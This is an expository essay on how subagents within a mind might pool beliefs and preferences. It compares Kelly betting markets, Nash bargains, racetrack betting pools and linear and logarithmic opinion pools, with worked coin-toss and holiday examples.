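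Another case involves the last 1,000 people alive, who can take a 51 percent chance that everybody survives or let a random 500 survive for certain. The first option gives each person a better chance of surviving, but the geometric expectation of the number of survivors is higher for the second. This conflict with unanimity comes from multiplying over outcomes. A Nash bargain among the 1,000 would choose the first option, because it multiplies over people and each person's chance is higher.

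One participant objected that the proposal makes no sense, because "utility" is by definition the quantity whose ordinary expectation a consistent agent maximises. He said that if asked to write down values for a robot to act on, he would first ask how the robot would average them, then choose the numbers accordingly. Someone replied that "utility" can also mean how good an outcome is, which a person might judge before deciding how to treat risk. Another participant suggested multiplying for wealth, which can't fall below zero, and adding for welfare, which can.

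The objection about the robot is correct for any agent that satisfies the axioms, since its geometric average can be rewritten as an ordinary average of logarithms, provided that no value is zero. The objection fails for a group that prefers a coin toss to either of its results, because an ordinary average of two numbers can't exceed both of them. These points are mathematical, as are the facts about long-run growth and Harsanyi's theorem, so neither side needs to contest them. The two sides can still disagree about whether A and B together have preferences at all, and if so, whether those preferences must satisfy independence. A sceptic and a believer could watch the pair toss a coin to decide their evening, agree on every probability and utility, and still disagree about whether the pair wanted the toss or A and B had each merely accepted it.

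## When a subagent's wealth equals its weight

In the coin market, money moved between A and B by Bayes' rule, as influence, or weight, does in Critch's theorem. After one heads, both money and weight were split six to one. This match depends on the subagents' attitudes to risk, because weights follow Bayes' rule whatever those attitudes are, while money follows it only if each subagent's utility is the logarithm of its money.

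### Weights under any attitude to risk

Suppose A and B have divided up claims on the coin in a Pareto optimal way. Suppose also that each values an extra dollar less as it gets richer. Then, as in Critch's proof, there are starting weights w_A and w_B for which the division maximises

w_A × E_A[utility of A's money] + w_B × E_B[utility of B's money]

Consider the money they will have after heads. If we moved one dollar of it from B to A, A's term would rise by w_A, times the probability A gives to heads, times the satisfaction A gets from one more dollar. B's term would fall by the corresponding product. At the maximum these must be equal, or moving the dollar one way or the other would raise the total. Writing h for a subagent's money after heads, p for its probability of heads and u′ for the satisfaction from one more dollar:

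w_A × p_A × u_A′(h_A) = w_B × p_B × u_B′(h_B)

The products w × p are the ones in Bayes' rule, and they don't depend on the utility functions. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) uses the same condition for any number of traders and rounds.

The utility functions matter when we solve for the money. If utility is logarithmic, one more dollar is worth 1/h, so the condition says that A and B hold money in the ratio of their updated weights. A broader family has constant relative risk aversion, which means that a person stakes the same fraction of their wealth on a given bet whether they are rich or poor. One more dollar is then worth 1/h^g, where a higher g means more caution. The logarithm has g = 1, the square root has g = 1/2 and −1/w has g = 2. Within this family, if A and B have the same g,

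h_A / h_B = (w_A p_A / w_B p_B)^(1/g)

If the starting weights are equal and the coin lands heads, the ratio in brackets is six. With g = 2, A then holds √6, or about 2.45, times as much money as B, which is 71 percent of the total. A's posterior weight is 86 percent. The harmonic average discussed earlier also gave A 71 percent, because maximising a harmonic average is the same as setting g = 2.

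| | A's share after heads | A's share after tails |
|---|---|---|
| Weight, for any utility | 86% | 31% |
| Money, square-root utility (g = 1/2) | 97% | 16% |
| Money, logarithmic utility (g = 1) | 86% | 31% |
| Money, −1/w utility (g = 2) | 71% | 40% |

Over several tosses, the exponent applies to the whole product of probabilities. After two heads the weights are 36 to 1, and with g = 2 the money is split 6 to 1, so the split matches the beliefs of somebody who counts every toss as half a toss.

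A and B can reach such a division just by trading. By a standard theorem of economics, a market reaches a Pareto optimal division when traders take prices as given and there is a claim on every outcome, so suitable weights exist even though nobody chose them. With g = 2 and 100 dollars each, A and B trade at 32 cents instead of 35 and end up exactly as in the last row of the table. With square-root utility, the equal weights in the table correspond to A starting with about 95 dollars and B with 105. So weight and wealth can differ even before the coin toss.

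Under logarithmic utility, a subagent's wealth share equals its weight from the start. QuantEcon's *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Financial Markets*, an online economics lecture, gives an example in which two people's uncertain incomes always add up to one. Person 1 expects to get half on average, but person 2 expects person 1 to get five sevenths. Person 1's wealth share and weight are both 10/17, or 59 percent, because person 2's optimism about person 1's income makes claims on it expensive. The wealth share, the weight and the Bayesian posterior are then equal after every observation. According to the economist Norman, when utility is logarithmic and some further conditions hold, people's shares of consumption follow the replicator dynamics from biology, in which a type's share of a population grows in proportion to its fitness relative to the average.

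So the sceptic is right that the market result needs logarithmic utility, and that this utility describes a taste. A defender of the single rule can answer that a hypothesis about a coin has no tastes, so we are free to give it logarithmic utility. That answer works for A and B as theories of a coin, but it is less convincing for subagents that want things, since their attitudes to risk are part of what they want.

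### Betting a fraction of the Kelly stake

Many gamblers stake some fixed fraction k of the Kelly amount. They usually say that the full stake is too volatile or that their probabilities may be wrong. Beygelzimer and colleagues found another way to read the practice. If p is the bettor's belief and m is the price, then

k × (p − m) / (1 − m) = (p′ − m) / (1 − m), where p′ = kp + (1 − k)m

The right-hand side is the full Kelly stake for someone who believes p′, a mixture of the bettor's probability and the market's. This mixture can be the correct Bayesian belief. If the bettor has based their estimate on t tosses and thinks the price reflects t′ other tosses, they should set k to t / (t + t′). Half-Kelly betting therefore suits someone who thinks the price reflects as many other tosses as they have seen.

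The price is easy to find, because a bettor with wealth w who stakes a fraction k of the Kelly amount bets exactly like a full Kelly bettor with wealth kw. The price is therefore the average of the bettors' beliefs weighted by k times wealth:

m = (k₁w₁p₁ + k₂w₂p₂ + …) / (k₁w₁ + k₂w₂ + …)

If everyone uses the same k, it cancels. A and B's first price is still 35 cents when both bet half-Kelly.

A forum commenter took this as a sign that Kelly betting isn't special, since the market clears at the same price whenever all the bettors use the same fraction of Kelly. Demski agreed about the first price, but pointed out that under fractional betting the winners win less and the losers lose less, so the wealth shares that set the next price move less than Bayes' rule requires. He concluded that any strategy that moves money by Bayes' rule must have the same payoffs as Kelly betting.

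If A and B bet half-Kelly, A stakes 19.23 dollars on heads and B stakes 35.71 on tails. After heads, A has 135.71 dollars, or 68 percent of the money. The next price is 44 cents, but Bayesian updating would make it 53.

| Tosses | A's share, full Kelly | A's share, half-Kelly |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 86% | 68% |
| Heads, then heads | 97% | 80% |
| Heads, then tails | 73% | 58% |
| Tails, then heads | 73% | 60% |

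Half-Kelly betting looks a lot like having g = 2. At the bookmaker's even odds, for example, the −1/w bettor staked 10.1 dollars, about half of Kelly's 20. But the last two rows of the table show that a later toss counts for more than an earlier one under half-Kelly betting, while the order of the tosses doesn't affect the final division when g = 2, as with Bayes' rule.

Beygelzimer and colleagues saw the same effect in a simulated market of 100 bettors who each staked a fifth of the Kelly amount on an event with a true probability of one half. Over 150 rounds, the price kept swinging while the observed frequency settled. The price closely matched a discounted frequency in which each round counts 0.96 times as much as the one after it, so a result 17 rounds old has half the influence of the latest. They tuned the 0.96 by hand to fit this run, so it is not a general law. After the 150 rounds,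 69 of them successes, wealth was spread much more evenly across the bettors than the Bayesian posterior was. They also could not match it to a posterior based on fewer rounds.

Garrabrant's picture of two agents sharing a wallet shows why a half-Kelly bettor departs from Bayes' rule. Before the toss, A puts 50 dollars behind its own theory and another 50, which it does not bet, behind the market's view that heads has a 35 percent chance. After heads, the first 50 has grown to 85.71 and the other is still 50. A Bayesian would now give A's theory a weight of 63 percent. A half-Kelly bettor goes back to trusting both equally by moving 17.86 dollars to the market's view, which predicted worse. Garrabrant describes this as subsidising deference to the market, and he thinks it reasonable for somebody who doubts their own ability to update.

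This transfer accounts for the whole error in the price. If A and B never rebalanced, they would have 85.71 and 14.29 dollars behind their own theories after heads, and the next price would be the Bayesian 53 cents. Beygelzimer and colleagues propose a similar scheme in which bettors treat themselves and the market as two experts, raising k when they have done better than the market and lowering it when they have done worse. After one heads, A's k would rise to 0.63 and B's would fall to 0.22. A bettor whose k starts at one half can lose at most half their wealth relative to not betting, by the same argument that bounded the market's log loss.

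### Learning from the price

The case for deferring to the market can be strong. Beygelzimer and colleagues mention an online forecasting contest, ProbabilitySports, in which the plain average of the forecasts beat 99.7 percent of the participants. In theory, if all traders are rational and know that the others are, the price is at least as informative as any one trader's belief, so everyone should set k to zero. Then nobody trades, the pricing formula becomes zero divided by zero, and wealth doesn't shift in response to the coin flips. This is the central idea of the no-trade theorems in economics.

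The theorems concern traders who disagree because they have seen different evidence, so they don't apply to fixed theories like A and B. Subagents that each hold private evidence, such as different memories, are more exposed to the problem, because trading on fixed beliefs discards information.

A middle course can beat both extremes. Suppose A and B both bet half-Kelly on the coin that lands heads 35 percent of the time, for which the full Kelly price settles near 60 cents. When the price is close to 60 cents, B's effective belief is halfway between 10 and 60 percent, which is the true 35 percent, so B gains on A. When the price is close to 10 cents, A's effective belief is 35 percent, so A gains on B. These effects balance at about 36 cents. The price keeps moving around that level, but it is much closer to the truth than either subagent's belief.

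*The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* reaches a similar result for markets in which traders learn naively from prices. The price is more accurate than the most accurate trader because the market doesn't obey Bayes' rule, at least not over the traders' original theories. But when one theory is correct, the market takes longer to converge on it. If A is right about the coin, A still ends up with the money under half-Kelly betting, but later than under full Kelly betting.

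### Who keeps the money in the long run

Economists have long conjectured that people with bad beliefs lose their money in markets. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, proved a version of this for any Pareto optimal division over infinitely many rounds. Which traders survive depends entirely on their beliefs and their discount factors, which measure how much they value spending a period from now compared with spending today. Attitudes to risk don't matter because, in the formula with the exponent 1/g, if the ratio of two weights shrinks to zero, so does any positive power of it. Risk aversion changes how fast a subagent loses its money, but not which subagent loses it.

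Blume and Easley's earlier paper, from 1992, favoured Kelly bettors in a comparison of rules for saving and betting, including rules that no rational trader would choose. As they restate its main result, a trader ends up with all the wealth if it saves at least as large a fraction of its wealth as anyone else and divides its bets in proportion to the true probabilities. A trader that is right about the probabilities but bets by another rule can go broke.

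The two results fit together because the traders in the later model choose how much to save. A square-root trader who knows the true odds bets too aggressively for long-run growth, but it also expects high returns and so saves more, which more than makes up for the aggressive bets. If a collective fixes how much its subagents may spend, accurate beliefs are not enough to protect a subagent's wealth, and Kelly's rule again has an advantage over other ways of betting.

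For independent tosses, Blume and Easley combine patience and accuracy in a survival index:

survival index = ln(discount factor) − excess log loss

The excess log loss is the trader's average log loss minus that of somebody who knows the true probabilities. Any trader whose index is below the highest one in the market eventually loses its share. Suppose the coin lands heads 60 percent of the time. One subagent knows this and has a discount factor of 0.95, while another believes 55 percent and has a discount factor of 0.96. The mistaken subagent's excess log loss lowers its index by only 0.005, while its greater patience adds 0.010, so it ends up with all the money and the price settles at 55 cents. A subagent's wealth therefore depends on its thrift as well as its accuracy, and one that spends freely today loses its influence on the collective's forecasts even if its own are accurate.

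Traders who learn don't all survive either. If several equally patient Bayesians each include the truth among their hypotheses, they all learn it, but those with fewer unknown quantities to estimate learn it faster and do better in the market. Their advantage grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

If no trader's model is correct, money goes to the trader with the smallest excess log loss. QuantEcon simulates two traders with different models of a random quantity. In one experiment, a fair coin toss each round decides which of the two models generates the quantity. The traders start with equal weights, so the price initially matches the true mixture, then moves away from it, as A and B's price moved away from the truth with the 35 percent coin. After 100 rounds, the trader whose model is closer to the mixture holds 92 percent of the wealth on average across 10,000 runs.

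If two traders are equally wrong, neither permanently ends up with nearly all the wealth. A and B are equally wrong if the coin lands heads about 31.2 percent of the time. The logarithm of the ratio between their fortunes then fluctuates without a trend, and the price swings forever between values near 10 cents and values near 60 cents.

All these results assume that the collective's total money stays within fixed limits. If it grows, attitudes to risk matter again. For traders with constant relative risk aversion g, the index gains a term, (1 − g) × ln(growth factor per round). Suppose the total grows by 2 percent a round, and a subagent with g = 2 knows that the coin lands heads 60 percent of the time. Its extra term is −0.020. A rival with the same discount factor and logarithmic utility that believes 55 percent loses only 0.005 for its error, so the rival wins. Blume and Easley explain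 that g matters here because it affects the timing of spending, which has little to do with risk. A trader with a high g who expects to be richer later wants to spend more now. The extra term is zero when g = 1, so growth makes no difference among subagents with logarithmic utility.

### When some claims are missing

The derivation of the weights moved one dollar from B to A after heads and changed nothing after tails. This requires that A and B can trade a separate claim on each outcome. If they could only lend each other money at a fixed rate, any transfer would change their holdings after both heads and tails, and no condition would tie their holdings after heads to the probabilities they gave to heads.

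In an example from Blume and Easley, the better forecaster loses wealth share because a claim is missing. Two traders save by buying the same asset, which always doubles their money. One knows this, and the other expects it to triple their money every time. The optimist saves more each round, and ten rounds after they held equal wealth, the accurate trader has 1.7 percent of the total. The accurate trader can't profit from knowing better, because no one sells a claim that pays if the asset doubles rather than triples. Blume and Easley admit that the example is contrived, but its mechanism is general. When claims are missing, a trader's beliefs also affect how much it saves, and a mistake that leads to more saving can increase its share of wealth.

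Missing claims don't always drive traders out. Guerdjikova and Quiggin (2019) study markets in which some traders can bet only on coarse distinctions between outcomes while others can bet on finer ones. All traders survive if they have the same correct beliefs and equal discount factors, and if, of any two traders, one can bet on every distinction the other can.

### A market of two

The price-taking assumption causes the most trouble for a mind with only a few subagents. Traders who take the price as given ignore their own effect on it. This is reasonable for one trader among thousands, but A and B are the entire market, so each one's bets can move the price substantially.

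Suppose B still takes the price as given, but A works out how many claims B would sell at each price. A now does best by buying 73 claims on heads instead of 110, which lowers the price from 35 cents to about 23. The geometric expectation of A's wealth, under A's own beliefs, rises from $113.79 to $121.51.

| | Price of heads | A after heads | A after tails | A's share after heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
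| A takes the price as given | $0.35 | $171.43 | $61.54 | 86% |
| A anticipates B's sales | $0.23 | $156.42 | $83.20 | 78% |

Both subagents have logarithmic utility, yet A's share after heads no longer matches the posterior, and the price is no longer the average of their beliefs. No single set of starting weights explains the result, because A would need a starting weight of 37 percent to get its share after heads and 62 percent to get its share after tails. A has made itself better off, mostly at B's expense, by leaving some of the possible gains from trade unclaimed.

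We could prevent this by replacing A with a hundred subagents, each with A's theory and one dollar. Their Kelly bets would add up to A's, so the price-taking outcome would be the same, and none of them could move the price much alone. But they could still agree to hold back together, which would have the same effect as A holding back. B could also hold back, by selling fewer claims to push the price up. A and B would then be bargaining over the price, and the market model doesn't predict what price they would reach.

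## Bargains between subagents and bargains between possible worlds

The Kelly market matches a Nash bargain among four parties: A after heads, A after tails, B after heads and B after tails. An ordinary Nash bargain between subagents has only two parties, A and B, and each judges a deal by what it expects to get from it before the toss. The two-party bargain leads to a different price, and under it money doesn't move by Bayes' rule.

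### Two places for the logarithm

Let w_i be a subagent's bargaining power, which is one half for both A and B, and let a failed negotiation leave everybody with no money. The two bargains then maximise:

Four selves: the sum over subagents and outcomes of w_i × p_i(x) × log h_i(x)

Two subagents: the sum over subagents of w_i × log(p_i(heads) × h_i(heads) + p_i(tails) × h_i(tails))

As before, h_i(x) is the money subagent i will hold after outcome x. The four-self bargain takes the logarithm of each of these amounts separately. Since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, no subagent can end up with nothing after an outcome it considers possible. The two-party bargain takes the logarithm of each subagent's expected money, so a subagent can accept having nothing after heads if it gets enough after tails.

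A and B have 200 dollars between them, so they have 200 claims on heads and 200 on tails to divide. Giving A all the heads claims and B all the tails claims maximizes the product of their expectations. A then expects 0.6 × 200 = 120 dollars and B expects 0.9 × 200 = 180. Moving one tails claim from B to A would raise A's expectation by a third of one percent and lower B's by half of one percent, so the product would fall. Moving one heads claim from A to B would lower it even more.

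A single toss now bankrupts either A or B. After heads, A has all the money, whereas Bayes' rule would give A's theory a probability of 6/7. B has nothing left to bet, so the price of heads stays at 60 cents permanently. If ten tails followed, a Bayesian would be 99.8 percent sure of B's theory, but the collective would still price heads by A's theory.

### The betting pool

Economists have known this division since 1959, when Eisenberg and Gale used a racetrack as a model for combining people's opinions. Racetracks pool all the bets on a race, take a cut, and share the rest among those who backed the winner. *Racetrack Betting and Consensus of Subjective Probabilities* (Brown and Lin, 2012) restates the model's conditions, which are that each bettor spends a fixed budget and backs only the horses with the highest ratio of the bettor's own probability to the horse's share of the pool. Eisenberg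 and Gale proved that there is always exactly one set of shares at which nobody wants to move a bet, and these shares serve as the group's probabilities.

For A and B the shares are 50 percent each. A's ratio is 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2 for heads and 0.8 for tails, so A puts 100 dollars on heads. B's ratios are 0.2 and 1.8, so B puts 100 dollars on tails.

The link to bargaining is in the proof, which Patz and Picur (1975), in *Obtaining Consensus Probability Distributions and the Pari-Mutual Method*, work through. Eisenberg and Gale divide the claims on each horse so as to maximise the sum, over bettors, of budget times the logarithm of expected winnings. This is the two-party objective with budgets as bargaining powers. The share of the pool bet on a horse comes out as the largest value, over all bettors, of

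budget × probability for the horse / expected winnings

with the total budget and the total winnings both set to one. For heads, A's figure is 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.6 = 0.5 and B's is 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.9, or about 0.06, so the price is 0.5.

Patz and Picur's example has three bettors with equal budgets:

| | Horse 1 | Horse 2 | Horse 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bettor 1 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Bettor 2 | 75% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
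| Bettor 3 | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Betting pool | 50% | 33.3% | 16.7% |
| Plain average | 61.7% | 27.5% | 10.8% |

Bettor 1 thinks horses 1 and 2 are equally likely to win but stakes everything on horse 2, which pays more. Bettor 3 splits their money between horses 1 and 3. The pool has less on the favourite and more on the outsiders than the average opinion would suggest.

Brown and Lin prove that this happens in any two-horse race if the bettors' beliefs follow a Beta distribution and the average bettor prefers one horse. They suggest it may partly explain why bets on favourites tend to return more than bets on longshots at real racetracks. They also show that bettors needn't calculate the equilibrium. If people arrive one at a time and each stakes a dollar on whatever looks best at the current odds, the shares converge to Eisenberg and Gale's with probability one.

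With two outcomes, the pool price is the number m for which bettors who assign heads a probability above m hold a fraction m of the money. So the price depends on which side of it each bettor's probability falls, and usually not on how far away that probability is. If B's probability for heads fell from 10 percent to 1 percent, the pool price would stay at 50 cents, while the wealth-weighted average probability would drop from 35 percent to 30.5 percent.

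Adding traders doesn't bring the pool much closer to Bayes' rule. Suppose a large crowd like the one Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated, with equal budgets and beliefs spread evenly from zero to one, bets through a pool. The price starts at 50 cents, and a first heads ruins everyone below 50 percent. The next price is 67 cents, which matches the Bayesian estimate. If tails comes next, it ruins everyone above 67 percent and the price falls to 57 cents, whereas the Bayesian estimate would return to 50 percent. The pool's price can never go below 50 cents again, however many tails follow, because every trader with a belief below 50 percent is already ruined.

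### What each subagent can fall back on

Eisenberg and Gale's bettors have no fallback, because the objective gives a bettor with no claims a utility of zero. A and B could reasonably say that, if they don't reach an agreement, each will keep its 100 dollars. The Nash bargain then maximises the product of their gains over 100. A still takes all the heads claims. If it also takes t of the tails claims, the product is

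(20 + 0.4t) × (80 − 0.9t)

which is largest at t = 19.4, or about 10 percent of the tails claims. B had more to gain than A from the old deal, so taking account of the fallback shifts the division towards A. A now holds both kinds of claim and would exchange them at a ratio of three tails claims to two heads claims, which implies a price of 60 cents for heads. Changing what happens if talks fail has moved the group's probability from 50 percent to A's own belief.

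| Who bargains | If they fail to agree | A after heads | A after tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four selves | Nobody has any money | $171.43 | $61.54 |
| Four selves | Each keeps $100 | $100.00 | $100.00 |
| A and B | Nobody has any money | $200.00 | $0 |
| A and B | Each keeps $100 | $200.00 | $19.44 |
| A and B | They trade as Kelly bettors | $200.00 | $38.52 |

Only the first row agrees with Bayes' rule. In the second row, no money changes hands, so the collective never learns from its coin. A after heads can gain only at the expense of B after heads, who would rather keep the 100 dollars.

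Nash bargaining among subagents doesn't by itself determine how a collective learns. To get Bayes' rule from it, we have to count each subagent once per outcome and assume that all of them would have zero wealth if bargaining failed.

### Which uncertainty counts as "who I am"

Garrabrant's Kelly bettor takes a geometric average over the coin's outcomes, treating the outcome as part of who one is, whereas his bargains between people take an ordinary average over such uncertainty. For A and B, taking the ordinary average over the coin gives the betting pool, and taking the geometric average gives the Kelly market.

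One argument for counting the coin as identity is that it makes the boundaries between subagents irrelevant. Suppose a third subagent, C, joins with 200 dollars and a belief of 30 percent. If A and B bet separately, the pool price is 30 cents. If Marge, who has their combined money and average belief, bets in their place, the pool price is 35 cents. In a Kelly market the price is 32.5 cents either way. Anyone who thinks a collective's beliefs shouldn't depend on how we divide it into subagents has a reason to prefer the Kelly market. But this is a reason to want the coin to count as identity, and it may not persuade someone who doesn't already believe that it does.

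The drawback of this choice is that the four-self bargain can rule out a deal that A and B both want. In the Kelly market, each of them expects $127.47. If A instead took all the heads claims and 20 of the tails claims, A would expect $128 and B would expect $162. Subagents who care only about expected money would both vote for the change. The four-self bargain rules it out because it would leave B's after-heads self with nothing, even though B gives that self a one in ten chance of existing.

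Garrabrant would say that protecting this self is the point, but he doesn't protect every such self. In his example of a couple choosing between Atlanta and Boston, tossing a coin beats choosing either city only if the toss belongs to the ordinary average. If the result of the toss counted as part of identity, one partner would get nothing under each result, and the product would be zero. His account of Kelly betting keeps deliberate randomising in the ordinary average and treats only the state of the world as part of identity.

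That rule is clear, but it has an odd consequence. Suppose the couple can choose either by generating a random number or by using a coin that somebody has already tossed and covered, which they both think is fair. Their chances are the same either way, yet the rule gives the random number a high score and the covered coin a score of zero. Neither Nash's conditions nor the probabilities require treating the two differently.

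Another way to put a logarithm on each outcome is to suppose that A and B have logarithmic utility in money. They can then strike an ordinary two-party bargain, with $100 each as the fallback, without reference to possible selves. Such subagents split the money in proportion to their weights, so the bargain only has to set the starting weights, which here are 51.1 percent for A and 48.9 percent for B. Updating these weights by Bayes' rule gives A $172.49 after heads and $63.43 after tails.

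When subagents have preferences, whether to treat each one as a separate bargainer for each outcome of the coin depends on how they value money. If they value it linearly, treating them as separate bargainers replaces their preferences with different ones. For subagents that are only theories about a coin, the choice is a matter of convenience, and separate bargainers are more convenient because they give Bayes' rule.

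### Three group probabilities for one coin

The wealth-weighted average of the Kelly market is an example of a linear pool, a group probability formed by averaging the members' probabilities. The other common method is the logarithmic pool. It multiplies the members' probabilities for each outcome, each raised to the power of its weight, and rescales the results to add up to one. For A and B with equal weights, the products are

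heads: √(0.6 × 0.1) = 0.245

tails: √(0.4 × 0.9) = 0.6

and heads gets 0.245 / 0.845, or 29 percent. The linear pool says 35 percent and the betting pool says 50.

One way to choose between them is to see what happens when everyone gets the same evidence. Suppose somebody looks at the tossed coin and reports heads, and everyone agrees that such reports are right 80 percent of the time. Bayes' rule then multiplies the odds of heads by four. The group could apply the rule to its pooled probability. Or each member could update their own probability, which takes A to 86 percent and B to 31 percent, and the group could then pool the results with the same weights as before.

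| Pool | Before the report | Pool first, then update | Update first, then pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 35% | 68% | 58% |
| Betting pool | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Logarithmic | 29% | 62% | 62% |

Only the logarithmic pool gives the same answer in both orders, and it does so whatever the members' beliefs. The betting pool's price doesn't change if the members update first, because A's probability is still above 50 percent and B's is still below.

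The order of updating and pooling matters to a group that bets. Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak (2014), in *Groupthink*, extend to groups the argument that an individual who doesn't update by Bayes' rule can be sold a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. With the linear pool in the table, a trader can sell the group a claim on heads for 68 cents before the report, agreeing to cancel the sale if the report is tails. If the report is heads, the members update separately and pool again, so the group sells the claim back for 58 cents. The trader gains ten cents if the report is heads and nothing if it is tails. By also staking six cents with the group on a bet that pays ten if the report is tails, the trader makes about four cents either way.

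Kelly bettors escape this if they can also trade claims on the report. A gave a heads report a 56 percent chance and B gave it 26 percent, so A's share of the money rises to 68 percent when the report arrives. Weighting their new probabilities for heads, 86 and 31 percent, by the new shares gives 68 percent, which matches the table's third column. The linear pool therefore agrees with Bayes' rule when its weights are also updated by Bayes' rule. If nobody sells claims on the report, no money moves when it arrives and the price is 58 cents.

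A group can update consistently on evidence without learning which of its members forecasts better. A and B both think that earlier tosses tell them nothing about later ones. If we take the logarithmic pool of their forecasts for a whole series of tosses, heads has a probability of 29 percent on every toss, however the others land. The group conditions correctly on each result, but its forecast for the next toss never changes. The logarithmic pool handles evidence that bears on both theories in the same way, but it doesn't shift weight towards the theory that is doing better. The Kelly market does, which is why its probability of heads rose from 35 percent to 53 percent after one heads.

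### Bargaining over a belief

Subagents could also bargain directly over what the group should believe, without using money. The philosopher Robert Williams worked this out in two blog posts, the later being *Solving the epistemic bargaining problem* (2020). Each member keeps their own beliefs, but together they look for a "team credence", a probability that the team will use for its decisions and that any member can veto.

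Each member wants the team credence to be accurate. Williams measures inaccuracy by squared error, so a member whose own probability is a expects a team credence of x to score 1 − (x − a)². If the team fails to agree, the member gets 1 − δ, where a larger δ means that failure would be worse. The Nash bargain therefore maximises

(δ_A − (x − a)²) × (δ_B − (x − b)²)

Williams shows that, as long as both members care enough about reaching an agreement, the team credence is the plain average of a and b exactly when both would lose the same amount from failure. Otherwise it lies closer to the credence of the member with less to lose. For our A and B, equal losses give 35 percent. If A would lose 1 and B would lose 0.5, the team credence is about 27 percent.

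The bargain between two subagents produces the Kelly price, but this is a coincidence that depends on there being only two members. Williams gives an example with three members, two certain that a proposition is true and one certain that it is false. When failure is equally bad for all three, the team credence is 0.602, while the average of their credences is 0.667. Even with two members, the weights depend on how bad failure is for each, and a good forecasting record doesn't increase them. A team that averages this way after every piece of shared evidence is also vulnerable to the trader's trick.

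The case for multiplying is also weaker here than in Nash's original problem, because accuracy looks like something that two people can measure in the same unit. Williams concedes that denying this is "almost unintelligible" if accuracy is an objective relation between a belief and the truth. He replies that people may differ in how much they value accuracy compared with other things, in which case there is no obvious way to convert one person's gains into another's. Anyone unconvinced can instead minimise the members' total distance from the compromise, which gives an arithmetic or a geometric average, depending on how distance is measured.

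Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo, in *Bargaining over Treatment Choice under Disagreement*, consider experts with different prior beliefs who bargain over a treatment or policy. Under the Nash solution, the group acts as if it had a single compromise belief that leans towards the more pessimistic experts. The logarithms in the two-party formula could produce such a lean. The derivative of a logarithm is one over its argument, so an extra dollar of expected gain counts for more when it goes to a member who expects to gain little. Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo find that in some settings the group reacts so little to information that every expert ends up with less in every state of the world, which a Bayesian with any prior would avoid.

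### A group that every member prefers

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, ask when subagents would all benefit from joining a group that uses the logarithmic pool. They treat an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, and define its utility for an outcome as the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. In neural networks, training rewards a language model for the log-probability it gives the training text, and a network that adds up scores from several components before converting the total to probabilities is computing a logarithmic pool.

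By their definition, a member benefits from joining if its average utility is higher under the group's probabilities than under its own. Neither A nor B benefits, since A's average utility falls from −0.67 to −0.80 and B's from −0.33 to −0.74.

Lee and colleagues prove that no choice of weights can fix this when there are only two outcomes. A gave heads more than half the probability, so A benefits only if the group puts heads above A's own 60 percent. B benefits only if the group puts heads below 10 percent. Every pool lies between the two, so neither benefits. If both members lean towards heads, say with 60 and 80 percent, the pool still lies between them and the member at 80 percent loses.

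With three or more outcomes, everybody can gain. Imagine two subagents choosing dinner:

| | Pizza | Sushi | Curry | First subagent's average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First subagent | 90% | 9% | 1% | −0.36 |
| Second subagent | 90% | 1% | 9% | |
| Logarithmic pool | 93.75% | 3.125% | 3.125% | −0.32 |
| Linear pool | 90% | 5% | 5% | −0.45 |

The logarithmic pool cuts the probability of any dish that either subagent strongly dislikes and moves most of that probability to pizza. The second subagent's numbers mirror the first's, so both benefit. The linear pool makes both worse off, and Lee and colleagues prove that it can never help one member without hurting another. They compare it to letting a randomly chosen member decide alone, so each subagent runs some risk of getting the other's favourite. They also construct groups for which no positive weights in the logarithmic pool benefit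 everybody.

Lee and colleagues derive the logarithmic pool by adding the members' utilities, as Harsanyi's theorem requires. Because each utility is a logarithm, the pool multiplies the members' probabilities with weights as exponents, which makes it look like a Nash bargain. But the group gives every outcome a probability in proportion to its product instead of always choosing the outcome with the largest product, so the two subagents still have sushi about once in 32 dinners.

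The result applies to A and B only if a subagent's probability for an outcome measures how much it wants that outcome. Lee and colleagues take this reading from active inference, a theory in which an agent predicts the outcomes it tries to bring about. The reading suits subagents choosing dinner, but B gives tails 90 percent because of what it believes about the coin, and it cares about tails only because of its bets. Both subagents expect to gain from betting in a collective. In the Kelly market, each expects to turn 100 dollars into about 127, because each uses its own probabilities and thinks the other is wrong. Lee and colleagues' test instead uses the group's probabilities, under which neither subagent can expect to profit from the other.

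## Dividing money or choosing one action for all

When A and B trade claims on a coin, each claim has one owner, and what A does with its payout makes no difference to B. Most of a mind's decisions, however, affect all its subagents. An agent that stays at home for the evening keeps all of them at home, including any that wanted to go out. Economists call things like claims private goods, and things that affect everybody at once, such as street lighting, public goods. The theorem that A and B can reach a Pareto optimal division just by trading assumes that each trader cares only about what it holds, so it doesn't cover public goods.

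### Two subagents and one holiday

In a hypothetical example, an agent has a week off and two subagents, a climber who wants to go to the mountains and a swimmer who wants to go to the sea. They agree on all the facts. Each values its own favourite at 1 and the other's at 0. The climber has 60 tokens and the swimmer 40, and these shares also serve as their bargaining powers and as their weights.

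If the climber and the swimmer strike a Nash bargain and may agree on a lottery, they choose the probability p of going to the mountains that maximizes p^0.6 × (1 − p)^0.4, which is p = 0.6. If they instead buy probability at one token per percentage point for any destination, the climber spends 60 tokens on the mountains and the swimmer spends 40 on the sea, which gives the same lottery.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) prove in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* that this match is general. They model a person who is unsure which moral theory is right by treating the theories as parties, each with bargaining power equal to the person's confidence in it. If there are two theories and two options, and each theory's fallback is its worse option, the Nash bargain is the same as letting one theory decide alone, chosen at random with probability equal to its bargaining power.

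A weighted sum instead scores the lottery at 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p), which rises with p, so the agent goes to the mountains every year. In *Respecting your Local Preferences*, the world-saving part of Garrabrant's divided agent makes up two thirds of the agent and proposes, for the same reason, to take all the time. The part that wants to play doesn't accept this, and the two end up bargaining.

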